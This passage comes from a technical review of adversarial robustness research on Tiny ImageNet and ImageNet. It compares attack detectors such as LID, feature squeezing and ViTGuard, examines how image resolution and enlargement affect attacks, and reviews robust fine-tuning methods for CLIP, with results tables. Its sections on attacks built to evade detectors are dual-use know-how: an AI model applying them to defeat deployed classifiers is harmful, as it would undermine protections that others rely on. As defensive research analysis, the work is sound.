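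In the researchers' own tests, an attacker could often evade the image-based detector by making smaller changes to the images. With the perturbation limit cut from 8/255 to 2/255, AutoAttack still fooled the classifier on more than 98% of ImageNet images at every size, but the detector missed 40% to 46% of them. At 1/255, it missed about half. The version that uses inner layers missed only 1% to 4% at 2/255, but it still missed about half of the images attacked with DeepFool.

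Their networks also had no defence, so the results don't show how detectable attacks would be on the defended networks that RobustBench ranks. Adversarial training would force the attacker to make larger changes, which might be easier to detect. Aldahdooh and colleagues recommend combining defences with detectors for this reason.

The second conclusion, about small images, is partly right, but resolution may not be the main reason. At 1/255, AutoAttack succeeded on 56.4% of CIFAR-10 images, 73.7% of CIFAR-100 images and 99.7% of ImageNet images shrunk to 32 pixels, even though all three sets have the same resolution. The number of classes and the lower clean accuracy on the harder datasets more likely explain these differences.

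### Why the two studies disagree

A simple model shows how larger images can make detection either easier or harder. Suppose the fine detail in clean images has variance $v$ per colour value, and the attack adds noise-like changes with variance $u$. A detector that averages over $n$ values can measure the variance to within a standard error of about $v\sqrt{2/n}$. The number of standard errors by which the attack stands out is therefore

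$$\frac{u}{v}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} .$$

If the change per value stays the same, as it does when an attack uses its full L-infinity budget, this number doubles when images grow from 32 by 32 to 64 by 64 pixels. With a fixed L2 budget $\varepsilon$ spread evenly, $u = \varepsilon^2/n$, so the number becomes $\varepsilon^2/(v\sqrt{2n})$, which halves. Real photographs differ widely in how much fine detail they contain, so the gain from extra pixels is probably smaller than in the model.

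Lorenz and colleagues used the same L-infinity budget at every image size for all their gradient attacks, which favours detection on larger images. Aldahdooh and colleagues included L1 and L2 attacks, with the same budgets on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. These budgets allow less change per value on a larger image, and the drop is steeper for L1. Spread evenly, an L1 budget of 15 changes each value by about 1.2/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.3/255 on Tiny ImageNet. Some of the lower detection rates on Tiny ImageNet are therefore due to the smaller changes per value.

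The results for individual attacks partly support this. Four of the 13 shared attacks take repeated gradient steps under an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or 16/255. LID's average detection rate for these four fell from 95.1% on CIFAR-10 to 86.2% on Tiny ImageNet, while its rate for the other nine fell from 66.9% to 23.1%. The kernel density detector's rate fell from 94.0% to 80.0% for the four and from 39.9% to 7.0% for the nine.

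The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because the nine include FGSM, which also uses its full L-infinity budget. LID caught 81.2% of FGSM examples at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 27.9% on Tiny ImageNet. LID depends on how far an attack moves the network's internal values, and FGSM's single step may move them less than many steps do, even when the pixels change by the same amount.

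Another possible explanation is the classifier's uncertainty. Feature squeezing, for example, flags an image if simplifying it changes the classifier's prediction by more than a threshold. When the classifier is confident, simplifying a clean image hardly changes the prediction, so the threshold can be low. An uncertain classifier may change its answer from Labrador to golden retriever when a clean image is slightly blurred. The evaluator then has to raise the threshold to keep false positives at 5%, and more attacks go undetected.

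The table below gives clean accuracy and how often feature squeezing detects four attacks that search for a successful change without a fixed budget such as 8/255. JSMA changes a limited number of pixels.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | JSMA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.4% | 67.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | 95.0% | 67.0% | 62.3% | 93.1% | 94.4% |
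| CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 56.2% | 39.2% | 78.2% | 84.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65% | 24.8% | 37.0% | 28.7% | 48.9% |

For all four attacks, detection falls in the same order as clean accuracy. Resolution can't explain the first three rows, because MNIST images are 28 pixels wide and those in the other two sets are 32. The pattern fits uncertainty better than resolution, but it doesn't prove that uncertainty is the cause, because the datasets also differ in content and the researchers used different simplifications on MNIST.

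Some results that Aldahdooh and colleagues collected from earlier papers suggest that larger images are not in themselves harder to check for attacks. On full ImageNet, the same methods had detection rates well above those they reached on Tiny ImageNet. LID detected 82% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 14.5%, and scene statistics detected 84% with a false positive rate of 6.2%. Feature squeezing detected 43% of FGSM examples and 64% of examples from BIM, a close relative of PGD. The earlier papers used other networks and attack settings, so the comparison is rough.

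### One network for all three datasets

A more recent study, *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024), removes one of the main differences by using the same kind of network throughout. This is a different team from the Sun and colleagues who resized CIFAR-10. *ViTGuard* fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with every image enlarged to 224 by 224. With image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, clean accuracy was 95.4%, 85.9% and 85.0% respectively.

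The ViTGuard detector divides an image into patches, hides a random half of them and uses a second network, trained only on clean images, to redraw the hidden ones. It then runs both the original and the redrawn image through the classifier. One version of the detector compares the classifier's attention, which is the weight it gives to each patch. The other compares the classification token, a list of numbers that a transformer uses to make its final prediction. In both versions, a large L2 distance between the values for the two images marks the input as adversarial. The method assumes that redrawing leaves a clean image mostly intact but removes part of the perturbation from an attacked one.

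The table gives the AUC of older detectors and of both versions of ViTGuard on the 16-pixel-patch network.

| Detector | PGD: CIFAR-10 | PGD: CIFAR-100 | PGD: Tiny ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner: CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner: CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner: Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with uncertainty | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| LID | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
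| Natural scene statistics | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ViTGuard, attention | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| ViTGuard, token | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

LID does almost exactly as well on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10 here, and the kernel density detector shows no consistent decline. Their collapse in the earlier comparison therefore probably had more to do with the networks and how the detectors were trained than with Tiny ImageNet itself. The PGD figures are harder to compare across datasets because the budget was 0.06 (about 15/255) on Tiny ImageNet and 0.03 on the other two. LID's result is just as steady under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no such fixed budget.

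Results for feature squeezing also suggest that the network's uncertainty affects detection. Against Carlini-Wagner, the AUC falls from 0.97 on CIFAR-10 to 0.78 on CIFAR-100, where the original images are the same size but the network's clean accuracy is ten points lower. The AUC rises again on Tiny ImageNet. Against FGSM, however, the AUC is higher on CIFAR-100 (0.72) than on CIFAR-10 (0.55), so uncertainty explains at most part of the variation.

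The scene-statistics detector did worse on Tiny ImageNet, even with the doubled PGD budget. Enlarging a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels leaves it very smooth, so added noise should stand out. A 64-pixel image keeps more detail when enlarged, which may hide the noise better. Because the detector depends on image texture, the resizing method could affect its score as much as the original resolution.

ViTGuard does well on all three datasets, but its two versions have different weaknesses. On Tiny ImageNet, the attention version detected Patch-Fool, an attack that changes a few whole patches by any amount, with an AUC of 0.99, while the token version reached only 0.78. With 32-pixel patches, the token version also dropped to 0.75 against SGM, an attack transferred from another network. The researchers suggest running both versions and flagging an image if either detects an attack, though this can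 add false alarms.

The detector also uses some knowledge of attacks. Its redrawing network learns only from clean images, but the researchers used FGSM attacks to choose which classifier layer to compare. They chose the last layer on the two CIFAR datasets and the second layer on Tiny ImageNet. The detector makes each answer take many times as long, because redrawing an image takes 2.4 milliseconds and classifying it takes 0.2.

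### Attackers who know about the detector

Detection rates overstate the protection a detector gives when they are measured against attackers who don't know about it. The attackers in the comparison by Aldahdooh and colleagues knew the classifier but not the detector, and Lorenz and colleagues used attacks that were not designed to evade their detector. An attacker who knows how a detector works can add its suspicion score to the attack's loss and look for a change that fools the classifier while keeping that score low. As Aldahdooh and colleagues point out, Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten detectors with attacks designed for them. The ten included the kernel density detector, and later attacks also defeated LID and MagNet.

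Sun and colleagues tested ViTGuard against an attacker with full knowledge of it. They extended the Carlini-Wagner attack with terms that keep the attention and the token similar before and after redrawing. On Tiny ImageNet, this attack fooled the classifier on 42.4% of images without a detector. With both versions of ViTGuard running, it succeeded on 11.6% at a false positive rate of 1% and on 5.6% at 5%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 55.8%, 24.3% and 6.7%.

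ViTGuard stopped most of these attacks, but the attack itself may have been weak. The ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack left the same type of classifier with 0.04% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. With the extra terms added, the attack fooled the classifier less than half as often, even before detection. Better tuning might recover some of the lost successes. ViTGuard also hides different patches each time, which makes its response hard to predict from a single run. An attacker might get around this by averaging the loss over many random choices of patches.

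## What changes when models are pretrained and images are enlarged

The ViTGuard tests used enlarged images and transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset than the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. Sun and colleagues trained only the classification head of each network. The transformer with 16-pixel patches reached 85.0% clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for You and Lee's network, which was trained from random weights. PGD with a budget of 0.06 reduced the transformer's accuracy to zero.

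The gain in clean accuracy suggests that scarce data limited the earlier networks more than lost detail did. It doesn't prove this, because the architecture also changed and the pretraining data may have included some of the test photographs. Pretraining without adversarial examples clearly did not make the network robust.

### Enlarging adds values but no detail

Bicubic interpolation, a common way to enlarge images, calculates each new pixel from the 16 nearest original pixels. The enlarged image has 150,528 values, but all of them are calculated from the original 12,288.

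Pretrained networks do notice the missing detail. Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) describe pixelated images as a common real-world problem for models that combine vision and language. One of these is CLIP, which learned to match images with text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, report that CLIP had 62.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet but only 56.0% on Tiny ImageNet, even though Tiny ImageNet has a fifth as many classes. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who compared adversarial training methods.)

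Enlarging also raises the question of which picture the attacker changes. Write $U$ for the enlarging step and $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the enlarged picture. A change $\delta$ to the small picture changes the large one by $U\delta$. For small changes under an L-infinity budget, the largest possible rises in loss are

$$\text{before enlarging: } \varepsilon \lVert U^{T} g \rVert_1, \qquad \text{after enlarging: } \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 .$$

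If $U$ copies pixels, each original value controls about 12 values in the large picture, and its gradient is the sum of their gradients. When those 12 gradients have the same sign, the two attackers do equally well. When the signs are random, the gradients mostly cancel in the sum, and the attacker who works on the large picture can raise the loss about 3.5 times as much as the one who works on the original. Real networks probably fall between these two cases.

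When an image is enlarged by copying or plain averaging of pixels, the best attack on the enlarged image is always at least as strong as the best attack on the original, because every change available before enlargement is also available after it. Bicubic interpolation is a partial exception because it gives some neighbouring pixels negative weights, so a well-chosen perturbation can grow by half or more during enlargement.

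L2 budgets have the opposite problem, because copying pixels to enlarge the picture multiplies the L2 length of a change by 3.5. The same L2 budget is therefore much stricter on the enlarged picture. Sun and colleagues report a size of 2.46 for their Carlini-Wagner changes on Tiny ImageNet with the network that uses 16-pixel patches. That corresponds to 1.6/255 per colour value if they measured it on the enlarged picture and 5.7/255 if on the original.

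The studies differ in whether the attack comes before or after the image is enlarged. In the 2018 contest, attackers submitted 64 by 64 images, so a pretrained entry could enlarge them only after the attack. The 2026 resolution study also attacked images before CLIP resized them. The patch attacks on ViTGuard's networks came after enlargement. A 16-pixel patch in the enlarged image covers an area less than five pixels wide in the original, and the attacker could fill it with more detail than a 64 by 64 image can hold.

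In the work on CLIP, it is harder to tell whether the attack changed the small image or the enlarged one. Wang and colleagues resized all images to 224 by 224 pixels, and *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) describes the same step with bicubic interpolation. This suggests that the attack came after resizing, but an attack can also calculate gradients through the resizing step and change the small image. Researchers should state which image they attacked, along with the perturbation budget.

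### How CLIP learns to resist attacks

CLIP was originally trained on 400 million image-text pairs, according to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025). It turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog". To classify an image, it compares the image's embedding with the embedding of one sentence per class and picks the class with the closest match. It can therefore classify images from a new dataset without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

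*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) introduced TeCoA, a method that fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial images from one dataset and then tests it on others. Write $v_\omega(x)$ for the image embedding, where $\omega$ stands for the image encoder's weights, and $t_j$ for the text embedding of class $j$. The loss, as written out in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), is in this notation

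$$\min_\omega \sum_i \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{\exp\big(t_{y_i}^{T} v_\omega(x_i+\delta_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(t_j^{T} v_\omega(x_i+\delta_i)\big)} .$$

This method is ordinary adversarial training of CLIP, except that fixed text embeddings of sentences replace the final classification layer. Its weakness is that CLIP can lose much of its accuracy on other kinds of images.

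PMG-AFT, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds two penalties to limit this. Let $P_{\text{adv}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ be the fine-tuned network's class probabilities for the adversarial and clean image, and $P_{\text{orig}}$ the original CLIP's probabilities for the adversarial image. The loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}} \Vert P_{\text{orig}}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{adv}} \Vert P_{\text{clean}}),$$

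with both weights set to 1. The first penalty raised average clean accuracy over 16 datasets from 47.0% to 58.3% and robust accuracy from 27.0% to 28.4%. Adding the second raised robust accuracy to 32.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 55.7%.

The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 1/255, in percent. The two fine-tuned networks trained on Tiny ImageNet only.

| Method | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
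|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.0 / 0.4 | 89.5 / 42.2 | 62.5 / 17.6 | 62.0 / 6.1 |
| TeCoA | 48.8 / 19.3 | 66.8 / 40.8 | 41.0 / 24.4 | 43.7 / 16.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 46.9 / 14.8 | 84.0 / 67.0 | 58.4 / 38.3 | 56.8 / 17.3 |

Ten-step PGD was too weak for some of these tests. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced the original CLIP's accuracy from 42.2% to 9.0% and TeCoA's from 40.8% to 10.0%, while PMG-AFT still had 31.1% accuracy.

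The test sets may also have been small. All 12 PGD results that Wang and colleagues list for Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are multiples of 1/512, apart from rounding, as they would be if the team had tested 512 images from each dataset. A score of 19.3% would then have a margin of error of more than three points, so TeCoA's lead over PMG-AFT on Tiny ImageNet could be due to chance, although PMG-AFT's lead on CIFAR-10 is far too large to be.

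PMG-AFT still reached a higher average robust accuracy after fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet (32.0%) than on CIFAR-100 (26.1%). Its advantage over TeCoA was nearly the same with both training sets, at 5.0 and 4.7 points respectively.

### Later methods and their scores

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with TeCoA, PMG-AFT, FARE and TGA-ZSR. FARE uses no labels and is meant to keep an image's embedding stable under attack. TGA-ZSR uses the text to guide which parts of the image the network attends to.

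The paper's own method, SAFT, addresses a weakness of attacks based on a single simple sentence. An attack that pushes an image away from "This is a photo of a dog" may leave it close to a fuller description of a dog. In tests on six animal classes, every attack lowered the image's similarity to the simple sentence. Only 64.8% lowered its similarity to descriptions written by a language model, and only 28.6% did so when the measure also compared parts of the image separately. SAFT therefore attacks the image's average similarity to five descriptions per class. SAFT-L takes these descriptions from a language model, while SAFT-M takes them from a model that is also given sample pictures.

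The next table uses the same format, with 100-step PGD at 1/255. The first row is CLIP after fine-tuning on clean Tiny ImageNet images.

| Method | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.0 / 13.6 | 84.6 / 19.9 | 54.3 / 4.9 | 44.4 / 1.1 |
| TeCoA | 54.6 / 31.3 | 66.8 / 31.6 | 34.4 / 16.2 | 31.9 / 16.0 |
| FARE | 77.5 / 23.9 | 87.6 / 21.3 | 62.8 / 10.7 | 51.8 / 10.5 |
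| PMG-AFT | 47.4 / 32.5 | 71.2 / 50.6 | 40.5 / 26.4 | 23.7 / 15.0 |
| TGA-ZSR | 76.8 / 47.9 | 85.9 / 42.6 | 57.2 / 22.3 | 46.5 / 21.1 |
| SAFT-L | 73.5 / 53.3 | 85.8 / 52.3 | 57.3 / 28.3 | 46.6 / 22.7 |

PMG-AFT's clean accuracy on ImageNet differs sharply between the two tables, at 56.8% in its creators' tests and 23.7% here. That gap is far larger than the differences between most of the methods. The learning rates differ by a factor of two, which may be part of the reason.

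SAFT-L's lead over TGA-ZSR also depends on the attack and the number of descriptions used. Averaged over 15 other datasets, the lead is 3.9 points against PGD but only 1.2 against AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues chose five descriptions after trying every number from one to ten on Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of object photographs. Only five of the ten settings beat TGA-ZSR's average on those four datasets. With three descriptions, SAFT-L's robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 43.0%, below TGA-ZSR's.

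All these scores depend on a very small perturbation budget. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same kind of networks at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, TGA-ZSR scored 16.8% on Tiny ImageNet, SAFT-L 15.9% and TeCoA 1.6%. None of the four methods tested scored above 2.5% on ImageNet. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) adds a stronger setting of only 2/255.

Even at 1/255, a large pretrained model does not guarantee a better result. The small seven-layer network from the work on certified training, trained with PGD on Tiny ImageNet alone, had 33.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the CLIP networks reached 27.2% with TeCoA, 30.0% with PMG-AFT and 50.4% with SAFT-L. If the CLIP networks were attacked on the enlarged images, they faced a harder test, so it is uncertain how they truly compare with the small network.

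### Does ImageNet give the same ranking?

Zhang and colleagues also used the same methods to fine-tune networks on full ImageNet, which allows a direct comparison. They made ten passes over Tiny ImageNet but only one over ImageNet, because they lacked the computing power for more. The networks therefore processed about 1 million images from Tiny ImageNet and 1.28 million from ImageNet.

The table shows robust accuracy (%) under 100-step PGD at 1/255. The first two numeric columns give each network's accuracy on the dataset it was trained on. The last two give averages over the 14 datasets that neither run used for training. These differ from the published averages, which seem to include ImageNet for most methods fine-tuned on it.

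| Method | Tiny ImageNet, trained and tested | ImageNet, trained and tested | Other datasets, trained on Tiny ImageNet | Other datasets, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 31.3 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 32.2 |
| FARE | 23.9 | 26.0 | 18.4 | 32.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 32.5 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 33.7 |
| TGA-ZSR | 47.9 | 30.3 | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| SAFT-M | 50.8 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 32.3 |
| SAFT-L | 53.3 | 30.8 | 36.2 | 31.7 |

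When each network is tested on the dataset it was trained on, the Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet rankings have a rank correlation of 0.94, and only the two versions of SAFT swap places. This is some of the best evidence that a ranking on Tiny ImageNet can carry over to ImageNet. The size of the gains does not carry over, though, since TGA-ZSR beats TeCoA by 16.6 points on Tiny ImageNet but by only 1.8 on ImageNet.

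On the other datasets, which these methods are really meant for, the correlation is −0.20. PMG-AFT rises from fourth to first, SAFT-L falls from first to fifth, and TGA-ZSR falls from third to last. Training on ImageNet improves FARE by almost 14 points but makes TGA-ZSR and both versions of SAFT worse.

That negative correlation is fragile because five of the six methods score within about two points of one another after ImageNet training. It also depends on PCAM, one of the 14 datasets, which consists of medical images with only two possible answers. SAFT-L's score on PCAM drops from 47.1% to 11.2%, and without PCAM the correlation rises to 0.37. The safest conclusion is that results from fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet are of little use for predicting which method transfers best after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

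Enlarging the images also removes much of Tiny ImageNet's computational advantage. When both datasets' images are 224 pixels wide, a pass over ImageNet takes only about 13 times as much computation as a pass over Tiny ImageNet, because only the number of images differs. At the speed Zhang and colleagues report for SAFT-L, ten passes over Tiny ImageNet take about three hours on one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card, and one pass over ImageNet would take about four hours.

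Researchers still train on different datasets. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) fine-tunes on Tiny ImageNet, while *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, and *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) use ImageNet. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on captioned web images and uses Tiny ImageNet, which it calls a "toy" dataset, only to decide when to stop training. It reports an average robust accuracy of 38.4% at 1/255 with its full method.

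### Photographs the network may have seen

Every Tiny ImageNet picture comes from ImageNet, so a network's pretraining on ImageNet may have included the full-size version of a test image and its label. This depends on which part of ImageNet the test image came from.

The origin of Tiny ImageNet's validation images is unclear from image counts alone. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so at least half of Tiny ImageNet's 100 validation and test images per class must come from elsewhere. Tiny ImageNet's validation images could be exactly ImageNet's for the same 200 classes. But they could also come from ImageNet's training set, where even the smallest class has 732 images, enough to supply all 600 that Tiny ImageNet needs per class. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how overlap with the pretraining data affects robust accuracy.

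A researcher could find where Tiny ImageNet's validation images came from by shrinking the ImageNet photographs in those 200 classes to 64 by 64 pixels and searching for matches. If the images came from ImageNet's training set, networks pretrained on that set would already have trained on them, and their scores would be suspect. If they came from ImageNet's validation set, a network trained only on the training set should not have trained on them, apart from duplicates. CLIP is harder to check because its training images came from the web. They may include copies of ImageNet photographs, but with captions instead of ImageNet's labels.

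Class overlap also makes the term "zero-shot" misleading. Zhang and colleagues count Tiny ImageNet as a zero-shot test for a network fine-tuned on ImageNet, although that network has trained on all 200 of Tiny ImageNet's classes. Both they and Wang and colleagues also count ImageNet as zero-shot after fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet, which contains a fifth of ImageNet's classes.

In that test, all six methods fine-tuned on ImageNet had lower robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet than on ImageNet, even though Tiny ImageNet has fewer classes and the models had already trained on those classes, perhaps even on the same photographs. TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy fell from 30.3% to 15.1%, while its clean accuracy was almost the same on both. The blurring from enlargement probably hurt robust accuracy more than any overlap with the training data helped.

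Overlap between the pretraining and test images should matter less when all the methods start from the same pretrained network, and so share the same pretraining images, than when a pretrained network is compared with one trained from random weights. Testing on new photographs, like the 500 in the 2018 contest's final test, avoids the problem, but with so few images, a robust accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points.
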